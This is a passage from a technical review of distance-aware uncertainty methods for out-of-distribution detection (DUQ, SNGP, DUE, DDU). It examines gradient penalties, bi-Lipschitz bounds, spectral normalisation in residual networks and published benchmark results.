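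Networks with this kind of output date back to the 1990s, but they were hard to train, partly because the gradients became very small. DUQ's loss avoids this problem in the term that pulls an input's features towards the correct centroid. That term, −log K_c, is the squared distance divided by 2nσ², so its gradient grows with distance.

The centroids were another source of instability. DUQ updates them with a moving average instead of gradient descent. After each batch of training images,

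n_c ← γ n_c + (1 − γ) N_c

m_c ← γ m_c + (1 − γ) Σ_i W_c f(x_i)

e_c = m_c / n_c

where N_c is the number of images of class c in the batch and the sum runs over those images. The constant γ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. At 0.999, a new batch has a weight of only 0.1%, so the centroid averages over roughly the last thousand batches and moves slowly. This did not make training stable everywhere, since Postels and colleagues could not get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100.

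The average minimises only the terms of the loss that pull images towards their own centroid, although Van Amersfoort and colleagues state that, if the network's weights stay fixed, this update leads to the centroids that minimise the whole loss. The difference is small once the classes are well separated, because the terms that push images away from other centroids are then almost zero. The pushing also drives the centroids further apart with every batch, so DUQ needs a penalty on large weights to stop the centroids from drifting indefinitely.

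With these changes, DUQ classified 92.4% of Fashion-MNIST test images correctly, matching a softmax network with the same architecture. But the loss depends only on training images, so it doesn't control where the network maps OOD inputs in feature space.

### One-sided and two-sided penalties

To make the network sensitive to its input, DUQ adds a gradient penalty to the loss:

λ ( ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1 )²

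The gradient ∇ₓ contains the derivative of the summed kernel values with respect to each pixel. Its length is the sum's rate of change in the direction of steepest increase, and the penalty is zero only if this length is one. The coefficient λ weights the penalty relative to the classification loss.

This penalty is two-sided because it discourages gradients that are too short as well as ones that are too long. The one-sided version, λ max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1), discourages only gradients that are too long.

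| Squared length of the gradient | One-sided penalty | Two-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | λ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2λ | 4λ |

A constant network has a gradient of zero, so it escapes the one-sided penalty but not the two-sided one.

Penalising the gradients of the features themselves would be more natural, but the CIFAR-10 network has 512 features, and differentiating all of them takes a lot of computation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried to estimate these derivatives from random projections of the features. This could work on the Two Moons data but gave inconsistent results, and a less noisy version was unsatisfactory on larger datasets. The penalty instead uses the gradient of the sum of the kernel values, which takes only one backward pass because the sum is a single number.

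The gradient penalty slows training because it requires computing second derivatives. It increased DUQ's time per epoch from 27 to 103 seconds, almost as long as the 105 seconds for an ensemble of five softmax networks. DUQ saves time only after training, when it is about four times as fast as the ensemble.

### The results of 2020

Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared three versions of DUQ on Two Moons. With no penalty or the one-sided penalty, regions of high certainty extended from the crescents into empty space, even very far from the data. With the two-sided penalty, the network was certain on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else, including the gap between them. This supports the claim that smoothness alone is not enough, although the evidence consists of plots for one toy dataset. The plots required a small length scale, which had no effect on accuracy.

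The image experiments give a more mixed picture. These are the AUROCs for separating familiar from unfamiliar test images:

| Method | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 84.3% | 90.6% |
| DUQ without penalty | 94.8% | 86.1% |
| DUQ with two-sided penalty | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Ensemble of five | 86.1% | 93.3% |

On Fashion-MNIST, DUQ did much better than the ensemble, but it achieved most of its improvement over softmax without the gradient penalty. The best penalty weight, λ = 0.05, raised AUROC by 0.7 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs. Weights of 0.2 and above gave a lower AUROC than no penalty.

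Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ using a third dataset, NotMNIST, because tuning on MNIST would have made the test unfair. They considered this reasonable because the same weight was best for both datasets. However, weights of 0.05 and 0.5 both gave 94.6% on NotMNIST, while on MNIST they gave 95.5% and 93.2%.

On CIFAR-10, DUQ did worse than an ordinary softmax network without the penalty, and setting λ = 0.5 raised its AUROC by 6.6 points. Classification accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%, as expected if sensitivity and accuracy conflict. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the penalty matters more here because images within a CIFAR-10 class vary more, which pushes the network harder to map diverse images onto one centroid. They chose λ without OOD data, by measuring how well the certainty score separated right from wrong predictions on held-out CIFAR-10 images.

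In a test closer to practical use, they mixed familiar and unfamiliar images, rejected those with the highest uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every prediction on an unfamiliar image as wrong. DUQ beat the ensemble on Fashion-MNIST mixed with MNIST and performed about the same on CIFAR-10 mixed with SVHN.

These margins depend on the networks used at the time. The plain softmax network that Mukhoti and colleagues tested later scored 94.4% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, higher than both DUQ and the ensemble.

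### What the penalty leaves free

Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative. The penalty affects sensitivity only along the gradient, and they concede that the features could still collapse in directions orthogonal to it, of which there are 3,071 independent ones at each CIFAR-10 image.

In the two-feature example, suppose that the summed kernel values rise at a rate of one with x₁ and do not depend on x₂. The gradient is then (1, 0), which has length one, so the penalty is zero. Yet the network ignores x₂ and cannot distinguish (1, 1000) from (1, 0).

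A gradient of the right length doesn't guarantee the lower bound even with a single input dimension. The function |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, but it maps −3 and 3 to the same value. The penalty constrains the function near each training image, while the bi-Lipschitz condition also applies to pairs of inputs that are far apart.

Penalising the kernel values instead of the features has side effects too. By the chain rule, with J for the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels,

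∇ₓ K_c = −(K_c / (nσ²)) Jᵀ W_cᵀ (W_c f(x) − e_c)

The last factor is zero if an image lies exactly on its centroid. If the other centroids are far away, the whole gradient is almost zero, and the image incurs nearly the full penalty λ however sensitive its features are. So the penalty discourages the network from putting training images exactly on the centroids. This effect, which is different from making the features sensitive, may be part of why the penalty helps on CIFAR-10.

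The penalty is also only one term in the training loss. In their later paper on DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues describe it as a soft constraint whose stability and effectiveness depend on its weight. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi add that it provides no theoretical bounds on either Lipschitz constant, so the trained network may not be bi-Lipschitz.

They propose an extractor that satisfies the condition by construction:

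f(x) = argmax_y { y · x − F(y) } + αx

F is the sum of a network whose output is a convex function of its input and the term ‖y‖²/(2β). This term makes F curve upwards enough that the maximising y moves at most β times as far as x. Because F is convex, the maximising y never moves in a direction opposed to the movement of x. Adding αx therefore makes the features move at least α and at most α + β times as far as x, and a designer can set both bounds directly.

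On Two Moons, with α = 2 and β = 4, DUQ's region of certainty fit the data more closely with this extractor than with the original penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, the extractor raised the AUROC from 86.2% to 89.6% against MNIST and from 90.0% to 96.4% against NotMNIST. But the Fashion-MNIST network had α = 0, so its guaranteed lower bound was zero. The improvement may therefore come from the upper bound or the different architecture, and it isn't evidence that guaranteed sensitivity helps. The 86.2% baseline against MNIST was also well below the 95.5% that DUQ originally reached.

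For each input, the extractor has to search for the maximising y, which removes some of the speed advantage of a single network. In its basic form, it also produces as many features as there are input values, whereas image classifiers almost always produce far fewer.

### More pixels than features

The bi-Lipschitz condition cannot hold for all inputs when a network has fewer features than input dimensions. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* for any function from n dimensions to m dimensions with m < n. The lower bound would make the function one-to-one, and the upper bound would make it continuous. A theorem by Brouwer implies that no continuous one-to-one function can map an open region of n-dimensional space into fewer dimensions. A Wide-ResNet with 640 features must therefore violate the lower bound somewhere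 in every open region of the 3,072-dimensional pixel space.

The Borsuk-Ulam theorem implies that violations also occur between inputs that are far apart. For any continuous extractor of this size, every sphere around an image contains two opposite points with identical features. On a sphere of radius 10, those two inputs are 20 units apart.

Smith and colleagues also describe how to find inputs with nearly identical features. At any image, there are at least 2,432 directions in which the 640 features do not change to first order. A step of length ε in such a direction changes the features only by an amount proportional to ε². Taking C/ε steps, with a new direction each time so that the steps do not cancel, can cover a distance proportional to C while changing the features by an amount proportional to Cε. Choosing a small enough ε makes this change as small as one likes. Their practical algorithm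 takes random steps but removes the part of each step that would change the distance to the original features. With it, they found clear examples of collapse in trained networks.

The theorem does not imply that the inputs we care about collapse, because a lower bound can still hold on a smaller set of inputs, such as a low-dimensional curved surface or a finite collection of images. Liu and colleagues point out that a map can approximately preserve distances even when it greatly reduces the dimension. A random linear projection from 3,072 to 640 dimensions, for instance, typically preserves all the distances among 60,000 images to within about 20%.

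An OOD detector has to work on inputs that nobody has listed in advance. Photographs probably lie near a set with far fewer than 3,072 dimensions, but corrupted images, sensor faults and deliberate attacks may not lie near that set. Smith and colleagues consider collapsing pairs rare among natural images. They explain this by showing that, under certain conditions, networks with residual connections and spectral normalisation keep a lower bound on the distance between blurred versions of two images, though fine detail can be lost.

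Liu and colleagues accept the limitation and describe strictly preserving distance as "both impossible and likely undesirable". It is undesirable because tight bounds push the network towards copying its input, which leaves it little freedom to learn a classifier.

### Pixel distance and meaning

Even where the condition can hold, it may preserve the wrong distances. For example, a 28 × 28 image of the digit 1 might show a white stroke 20 pixels tall and two pixels wide on a black background, where white is 1 and black is 0. We can shift the stroke sideways by one pixel, or turn it into a 7 by adding a bar of eight by two pixels at the top.

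| Change | Pixels that change | Pixel distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | 40 | 6.3 |
| Add a bar to make a 7 | 16 | 4.0 |

The shift leaves the class unchanged but moves the image further than the bar does. In feature space, a useful classifier should put the 7 further from the original than the shifted 1. Suppose it puts the 7 ten times as far away. The shifted 1 must be at least 6.3L₁ from the original and the 7 can be at most 4L₂ from it, so L₂ must be at least about 16 times L₁. Bounds this loose barely constrain the order of distances in feature space.

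An extractor that completely ignored one-pixel shifts would violate the condition for every positive L₁, so the lower bound works against the invariance that convolutional layers are meant to provide. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge in the DUE paper that distances in input space are less meaningful for images.

Liu and colleagues reply that the condition should use a distance suited to the data manifold, the lower-dimensional set on which the data lie. With such a distance, the shifted 1 would be close to the original and the 7 would be far away, so sensitivity and accuracy would no longer conflict in this example. They give a similar example from language, where adding "not" to a sentence changes few characters but can reverse its meaning.

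They also argue that bounds in terms of pixel distance carry over to the better distance, with looser constants. If the better distance is ρ times the pixel distance for some pair of images, the constants for that pair become L₁/ρ and L₂/ρ. Bounds that hold for all pairs must therefore cover the whole range of ρ. If the better distance is 0.1 for the shift and 10 for the added bar, the values of ρ are 0.016 and 2.5. A network with L₂/L₁ = 2 for pixel distance could then have a ratio of more than 300 for the better distance, which guarantees very little. The argument also starts from a lower bound in terms of pixel distance, which a network with fewer features than pixels can satisfy only on a restricted set of inputs.

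Like the definition of distance awareness, the two-sided Lipschitz condition leaves the input distance unspecified. This distance has to cover OOD inputs as well as training data, and the OOD inputs may lie far from the manifold of the training images. If we had a distance that reflected meaning for all these images, we could directly measure how far a new image is from the training set, and there would be less reason to constrain the extractor.

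Redefining the distance also doesn't change DUQ's penalty, because the penalty still uses derivatives with respect to individual pixels. Postels and colleagues found that stronger bi-Lipschitz regularisation did not reliably improve OOD detection, and they suspect this is because it relies on Euclidean distance between images.

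## Spectral normalisation in residual networks

SNGP, DUE and DDU limit how far each layer can stretch a vector, which gives the upper bound of the bi-Lipschitz condition, and rely on residual connections for the lower bound. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found this faster and more stable than the gradient penalty it replaces. Such a network provably satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition under certain assumptions, but the image classifiers in the published experiments do not meet them.

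### The spectral norm and power iteration

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and equals the largest singular value of W. It is also the layer's Lipschitz constant, the smallest α such that any two outputs are at most α times as far apart as their inputs.

Computing all the singular values of a large matrix at every training step would be slow, so programs estimate the largest one by power iteration. They start with any vector v of length one, multiply it by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, rescale the result to length one, and repeat. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most, and ‖Wv‖ approaches the spectral norm. Take the matrix

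W = [ 3 0 ; 4 5 ]

with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its singular values are √45 ≈ 6.7082 and √5 ≈ 2.2361.

| Rounds | v | Wv | Estimate ‖Wv‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 5.0000 |
| 1 | (0.781, 0.625) | (2.343, 6.247) | 6.6717 |
| 2 | (0.716, 0.698) | (2.147, 6.355) | 6.7078 |

The estimate can never be too high, because no vector of length one can stretch by more than the spectral norm.

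Spectral normalisation then rescales the matrix:

W ← W · min(1, c / σ̂)

where σ̂ is the estimate and c is a coefficient that the designer chooses. If the norm is already below c, the matrix stays as it is. With c = 3 and the correct norm, the factor is 0.447, and the singular values fall from 6.71 and 2.24 to 3 and 1. With the first estimate of 5, the factor would be 0.6 and the norm would end up at 4.02, well above the intended limit. During training, programs often run only one round per update, as *probly* does for SNGP. This usually works because they keep v from one update to the next, and the weights change little in between.

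### The bound for a residual block

A residual block computes F(x) = x + g(x). Suppose that g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, with α below 1. For two inputs x and x′,

F(x) − F(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α) ‖x − x′‖

For the lower bound, we solve the same equation for x − x′ and apply the triangle inequality again:

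‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ + α ‖x − x′‖

Subtracting the last term from both sides gives

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α) ‖x − x′‖

So g can cancel at most a fraction α of the difference between any two inputs, leaving at least 1 − α. An appendix by Smith and colleagues gives this lower factor as 1/(1 + α), which is too high. If g(x) = −x/2, for example, the block halves every distance, but their formula gives two thirds.

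The factors of successive blocks multiply. For SNGP with L − 1 blocks, Liu and colleagues give the factors as (1 − α)^(L−1) and (1 + α)^(L−1). They allow α = 1, but the lower bound is then zero and guarantees nothing. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025), which applies the same result to predicting machine wear, correctly requires α to be below 1.

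A Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 12 residual blocks. If all of them preserved the dimension, the bounds would be as follows.

| α | Lower factor | Upper factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 | 530,000 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,200 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The inputs (1, 1000) and (1, 0) from the two-feature example are 1,000 apart. With α = 0.5, the theorem guarantees only that their features are at least 0.24 apart, while the features of two inputs that differ by 0.01 could be 1.3 apart. A detector could then score the OOD input as closer to the training data than a slightly noisy copy of a training point. These extremes occur if every block halves the distance between the first pair and multiplies the distance between the second by 1.5. Real blocks probably don't all shrink or all stretch the distance between the same pair, so typical distortion should be much smaller,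 but the theorem doesn't estimate it.

### Invertible residual networks

The bound for residual blocks comes from *Invertible Residual Networks*, in which Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) sought a single architecture that could classify images, estimate their density and generate new ones. Density estimation and generation require a network that can run backwards, from output to input.

They proved that a residual network is invertible if every g has a Lipschitz constant below 1. To recover x from y = x + g(x), one starts with x = y and repeatedly replaces x by y − g(x). Because g shrinks differences, each step brings the guess closer to the answer. If g(x) = −x/2, for example, the block maps 4 to 2. Starting from 2, the iteration gives 3, 3.5 and 3.75, halving the error each time. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) explains that the general case follows from Banach's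 fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a contraction (a map that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor) has exactly one fixed point and that the iteration converges to it from any starting point.

The inverse of a block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − α), which restates the lower bound. Invertibility alone would not be enough for OOD detection. For instance, the extractor (x₁, 0.001x₂) is invertible, but it maps an input with a very unusual x₂ close to ordinary inputs.

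The condition is sufficient for invertibility but not necessary. If g(x) = 2x, the constant is 2, but the block computes 3x, which is invertible. The condition also rules out some useful functions. With a single input dimension, every block with α below 1 is increasing, and so is any chain of them, so the network cannot represent −x. Even so, Behrmann and colleagues report that their invertible networks classified MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 about as well as ordinary residual networks.

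Reversible models could serve directly as feature extractors for uncertainty estimation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose not to use them for DUE because they don't reduce resolution, and so need considerably more memory, and because they can be hard to train.

### Why the network needs both parts

Without residual connections, spectral normalisation gives only the upper bound. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) has a spectral norm of 1, so it satisfies any limit of 1 or more, but it maps (1, 1000) and (1, 0) to the same point. Rescaling also shrinks all the singular values by the same factor, which makes the layer less sensitive in every direction.

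Residual connections alone are not enough either. A residual block x + g(x) with g(x₁, x₂) = (0, −x₂) removes x₂. An unconstrained network can learn this, and the ordinary residual network that Liu and colleagues trained on Two Moons mapped OOD points close to training points.

Still, an ordinary layer can discard x₂ with zero weights, whereas a residual block with zero weights keeps x₂ and has to learn particular non-zero weights to cancel it. Since training starts from small random weights and weight decay pulls them towards zero, a residual network should tend to keep features that do not help predict the labels. This tendency does not depend on any Lipschitz constant, so it may partly explain why networks that break the theorem's conditions still detect OOD inputs well.

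### Coefficients above one

The coefficient c departs most directly from the theorem. Smith and colleagues report that work on distance-aware networks typically used values between 3 and 6. DDU uses 3, and *probly* sets SNGP's limit to 6.

With such values, the lower bound no longer follows. For example, a coefficient of 3 allows g(x) = −x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and makes the block output zero for every input.

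The limit also applies to each weight matrix, but the theorem requires a limit on the whole function g. A ReLU never increases distances, so the constant of g is at most the product of the spectral norms of its layers. With two convolutions and a coefficient of 3, the product can reach 9. A block could then multiply distances by up to 10, and twelve blocks by up to 10¹², so the upper bound still exists but is too loose to mean much. At a coefficient of 6, one block could multiply distances by up to 37.

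Liu and colleagues chose this deliberately. They tune c on validation data so that they can trade some preservation of distance for more freedom to learn. Smith and colleagues likewise note that most single-pass methods worked better with constants above 1. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) tests whether spectral normalisation helps by preserving distances. Its search covers values of c from 0.5 to 3, so only some of the networks satisfy the theorem's condition.

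A network trained with a coefficient of 3 may still satisfy the theorem, because its weights need not reach the limit, but only measuring the trained network can show this. General descriptions often omit the distinction. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg write simply that spectral normalisation makes the learned representation approximately distance-preserving.

### Blocks that reduce the resolution

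The proof also assumes that x and g(x) have the same dimension, since otherwise they cannot be added. In a Wide-ResNet-28-10, two of the twelve blocks halve the height and width of the image. Their shortcuts can't pass x on unchanged, so the standard design uses a strided 1 × 1 convolution instead, which reads only every second pixel in each direction. The convolution skips three quarters of the positions, and the proof no longer applies to these blocks.

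Smith and colleagues proved that no extractor with fewer features than input values can be bi-Lipschitz. In this network, the number of features first falls below the image's 3,072 values at the final step. Each earlier block that halves the resolution also doubles the number of channels (the separate feature maps that a layer computes). The last block outputs 640 channels of 8 × 8 positions, or 40,960 numbers, and the final step averages each channel over its 64 positions, leaving 640. The proof therefore implies unavoidable collapse only at the final averaging, although earlier layers may lose information too.

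Mukhoti and colleagues made two small changes to their residual networks to increase sensitivity without losing accuracy. The first is average pooling in the shortcut, so every pixel contributes to the result. Averaging keeps the coarse structure of the image but still discards detail, since a patch with values 1, 0, 0, 1 has the same average as one with 0, 1, 1, 0.

The second change replaces the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope, usually 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. This matters most in the original ResNet design, where a ReLU follows the addition and the block computes ReLU(x + g(x)). An ordinary ReLU maps both −1 and −5 to zero, so the lower bound fails however small α is. A leaky ReLU maps them to −0.01 and −0.05, which keeps them distinct but makes their difference a hundred times smaller. Over several blocks, such factors would make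 the guaranteed lower bound negligible.

### Batch normalisation

Most residual networks also contain batch normalisation layers, which divide each channel by its standard deviation and multiply it by a learned scale γ. The Lipschitz constant of such a layer is the largest value of

|γ_i| / √Var_i

over its channels. A channel with a variance of 0.01 and a scale of 1 therefore multiplies differences by 10.

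SNGP applies spectral normalisation only to the convolutions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured the batch normalisation layers of trained residual networks and found Lipschitz constants of up to about 12, with 95% of the channels above 1. A convolution with a norm of 0.9, followed by a layer with a constant of 12, could stretch distances by a factor of up to 10.8. So even a coefficient below 1 would not have made these networks satisfy the theorem.

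DUE extends spectral normalisation to the batch normalisation layers. If a layer's Lipschitz constant exceeds the limit, DUE divides γ by the ratio of the constant to the limit, just as it rescales a weight matrix. The limits therefore set a finite upper bound for the whole network. They do not restore the lower bound unless the product of the Lipschitz constants of all the layers in a block stays below 1. With two convolutions and two batch normalisation layers, each limited to 3, the product can reach 81.

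Transformers also have residual connections, but limiting the spectral norms of their weight matrices does not limit how much their attention layers can magnify differences between inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* shows that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Estimating the norm of a convolution

A convolution slides a small set of weights, its kernel, across the image. It is a linear map, but writing it as a matrix would take far too much memory. For a layer with 160 channels of 32 × 32 positions, the matrix would be 163,840 × 163,840.

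The method that Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for training image generators rearranges the kernel into a much smaller matrix and normalises that. Behrmann and colleagues point out that for kernels larger than 1 × 1 this provides only a bound on the true norm. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with one channel and all nine weights equal to 1/3 becomes a row of nine numbers with Euclidean length 1, so the method gives a norm of 1. But on an image of constant brightness, the convolution adds a third of each of nine neighbouring pixels, which triples the brightness. Its true norm is 3, apart from effects at the edges.

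Behrmann and colleagues therefore used a method from Gouk and colleagues, which runs power iteration on the convolution itself. It applies the convolution to a random image, then the transposed convolution to the result, rescales and repeats. For the kernel above, the image gradually becomes constant and the estimate approaches 3. DUE uses the same method for large kernels.

This estimate is still too low after a finite number of rounds, so the rescaled norm can exceed c. The error matters most when c is just below 1. With c = 0.9, an underestimate of just over 10% pushes the norm above 1. Behrmann and colleagues checked their trained networks with a slower method that computes the norm exactly, and found that the constant of g was below 1 in every case. *Structure preserving deep learning* (2020) also notes that the method lacks a guarantee but works well in practice. With a coefficient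 of 3 or 6, small errors in the estimate matter much less than the coefficient itself.

### Preserving coarse structure

Smith and colleagues tried to explain why the method works although its original justification fails. They proposed that residual networks preserve differences in the coarse structure of images, even if they lose fine detail.

The analysis splits an image into frequencies. Low frequencies describe slow changes across the image, such as a dark object on a light background, and high frequencies describe fine texture. A strided convolution is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by dropping pixels. Dropping every second pixel turns both the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1 and the constant signal 1, 1, 1, 1 into 1, 1, so the two can no longer be told apart. Signals that vary slowly enough can be reconstructed exactly from the remaining pixels, by the Nyquist–Shannon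 theorem.

It is therefore enough to show that the blocks preserve low-frequency differences. The argument has four steps:

1. A convolution multiplies each frequency separately. If its spectral norm is below 1, it shrinks every frequency.
2. A ReLU multiplies each pixel by 0 or 1, which spreads content across frequencies.
3. If the difference between two images lies mainly in the low frequencies, this spreading moves some of it elsewhere, so the low-frequency part of the difference does not grow.
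4. So g shrinks low-frequency differences, and the triangle inequality gives a lower bound for x + g(x), as before.

"Mainly" here means that the low-frequency band contains more of the difference than any other band of the same width. The proof requires this to hold for the two images and for their feature maps at every intermediate layer, but Smith and colleagues could not prove it for the feature maps. The proof also requires g to be a contraction, which a coefficient above 1 does not ensure.

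They tested the assumption and the conclusion on small Wide-ResNets. For Fashion-MNIST, the assumption held in 86% of the cases tested at the input, but in only 18% to 54% at the intermediate feature maps. The conclusion held far more often. The table gives the share of cases in which g shrank the low-frequency difference, averaged over 25 training runs.

| Coefficient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Blocks 3 and 4 |
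|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 95% | 92% | 100% |
| 9 | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| No normalisation | 100% | 86% | 100% |

Results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were similar. Networks with coefficients above 1 often violated the condition early in training but later satisfied it almost everywhere. Smith and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this.

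The results support the idea that trained residual networks preserve coarse differences between ordinary images. They are weaker evidence for the role of spectral normalisation, because a network without it satisfied the condition in at least 86% of cases in every block. The tests also compared images from the same dataset with each other, whereas OOD detection depends on distances between unfamiliar and familiar images. Finally, a case counts as a success if g shrinks the difference between two inputs at all, but if g shrinks it by only 1%, the block could still cancel 99% of the difference.

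Smith and colleagues also searched for inputs with nearly identical features using only low-frequency changes, and still found them in standard networks. This does not contradict the theorem, since the intermediate feature maps can violate its assumption. To test this explanation, they added filters after every block to remove high frequencies. The search then found high-frequency changes that left the features nearly unchanged, but no low-frequency ones. The filters reduced accuracy a lot, so they are useful for testing the explanation but not as a remedy.

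The explanation covers fewer inputs than the original theorem would have, because it doesn't guarantee that the network preserves fine differences, such as sensor noise or an unusual texture. It also applies to the last feature map, before the network averages each channel over all positions. This averaging keeps only the lowest frequency, so two images whose final feature maps contain the same values in different places get identical features.

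### Setting both bounds directly

Another response to the gap is to build networks that satisfy the bounds by construction, such as Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's extractor. Its two constants apply to the whole extractor, so no product over layers makes them loose.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi measured how much looser layer-by-layer limits are. In one test, they trained networks to learn the function 50x under a limit on the overall Lipschitz constant. A limit of 50 should be enough, and their network reached zero error there, but spectral normalisation needed a limit of about 100. The ReLU may explain the factor of two. A simple way to represent 50x is 50·ReLU(x) − 50·ReLU(−x), which uses two layers with weights (1, −1) and (50, −50). The layers' spectral norms are √2 and 50√2, so their product is 100, although the function's slope is only 50.

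A second test used a function that jumps by 1 at zero. A network whose slope is limited to L fits this jump best by rising as steeply as L allows, so the test compared L with the steepest slope each network reached.

| Method | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 80.1% | 68.9% | 32.5% |
| BiLipNet | 98.0% | 58.9% | 6.8% |
| Kinoshita and Toyoizumi | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

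BiLipNet, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, also has guaranteed upper and lower bounds on how much it stretches distances. It alternates layers that preserve distances exactly with layers that stretch them within known limits. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi suggest that stacking many layers may loosen its bounds, as it does for spectral normalisation. They also tried BiLipNet as the extractor for DUQ but found no settings that made it competitive. All these tests concern the upper bound, but protection against collapse depends on the lower bound.

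The best evidence about the lower bound comes from their Two Moons experiments with DUQ, where a larger lower bound made the region of certainty follow the crescents more closely. They could also choose both constants without any OOD data, by taking the settings with the highest accuracy and, among those, the one with the largest lower bound.

In the direct approach, each extractor can represent only the gradient of a convex function. This excludes, for example, rotating the plane by 90°, even though a rotation preserves every distance. Stacking extractors removes this restriction, but then their constants multiply again. Each iteration also takes roughly ten times as much computation as it does for an ordinary feed-forward network, so by that measure an ensemble of five ordinary networks would need less computation. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi reduce the computation in a variant that applies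 the bounds to only some of the input variables, which requires knowing in advance which variables the features must not ignore.

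## How much of the improvement the constraint explains

The theorem behind spectral normalisation does not cover the networks that researchers test, so we can only learn from experiments how much the constraint helps OOD detection. In the published ablations on CIFAR-10, replacing softmax entropy with feature density accounts for at least as much of DDU's improvement as spectral normalisation does, and usually more. The DDU ablations don't isolate the effect of residual connections, but a later study tested these connections separately.

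### DDU's results in 2021

Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 25 runs. The OOD images came from SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small images from 200 ImageNet classes. The last three columns give AUROCs.

| Method | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 95.98% | 94.44% | 89.39% | 88.42% |
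| DUQ | 94.60% | 93.71% | 85.92% | 86.83% |
| SNGP | 96.04% | 94.0% | 91.13% | 89.97% |
| DDU | 95.97% | 97.86% | 91.34% | 91.07% |
| Ensemble of five (predictive entropy) | 96.59% | 97.73% | 92.13% | 90.06% |

DDU did better than the other single networks on all three datasets. Its lead over the ensemble on SVHN was smaller than the reported variation between runs, and the ensemble beat it on CIFAR-100. DUQ did worse than an ordinary softmax network on all three. These scores are several years old, so they help compare the methods' components but don't show what current detectors can do.

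The size of the improvement also depends on the architecture. With a ResNet-50, DDU scored 94.77% on SVHN, only one point more than softmax entropy and level with the ensemble's 94.75%. The improvement was larger after training on CIFAR-100, where the Wide-ResNet version of DDU scored 87.53% on SVHN, compared with 79.54% for the ensemble and 77.42% for softmax entropy.

All the methods did badly on ImageNet-O, which contains images of objects outside the thousand ImageNet classes. Its creators chose images that a trained classifier had confidently mislabelled, which explains why softmax entropy did no better than chance.

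| Network | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble of three (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.65% | 59.44% | 55.46% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 50.44% | 63.15% | 57.98% |
| VGG-16 | 50.51% | 51.73% | 56.56% |

DDU has the highest AUROC with both residual networks, but at 63% it still ranks more than a third of the pairs in the wrong order. If feature collapse were the main obstacle and spectral normalisation removed it, we would expect much higher scores.

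### Separating the score from the constraint

Mukhoti and colleagues also trained the Wide-ResNet without spectral normalisation. Together with the SNGP results, this allows a comparison of scores and constraints on the same architecture, with CIFAR-10 as the training data:

| Spectral normalisation | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Softmax entropy | 94.44% | 89.39% | 88.42% |
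| No | Feature density | 96.08% | 90.94% | 90.62% |
| Yes | Softmax entropy | 94.05% | 90.02% | 89.07% |
| Yes | Gaussian process (SNGP) | 94.0% | 91.13% | 89.97% |
| Yes | Feature density | 97.86% | 91.34% | 91.07% |

Suppose we start with the ordinary network, change the score to feature density, and then add the spectral normalisation constraint. On CIFAR-100, feature density adds 1.55 points and spectral normalisation another 0.40. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gains are 2.20 and 0.45. On SVHN, they are about equal, at 1.64 and 1.78.

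The order matters because the two changes interact. Spectral normalisation slightly lowers the AUROC of softmax entropy on SVHN but raises the AUROC of feature density. The theory predicts this, since keeping the features of unfamiliar inputs distinct should help a score that measures where the features lie.

Mukhoti and colleagues call spectral normalisation's effect on feature density minimal. That is fair for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but on SVHN the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell by almost half, from 3.92% to 2.14%.

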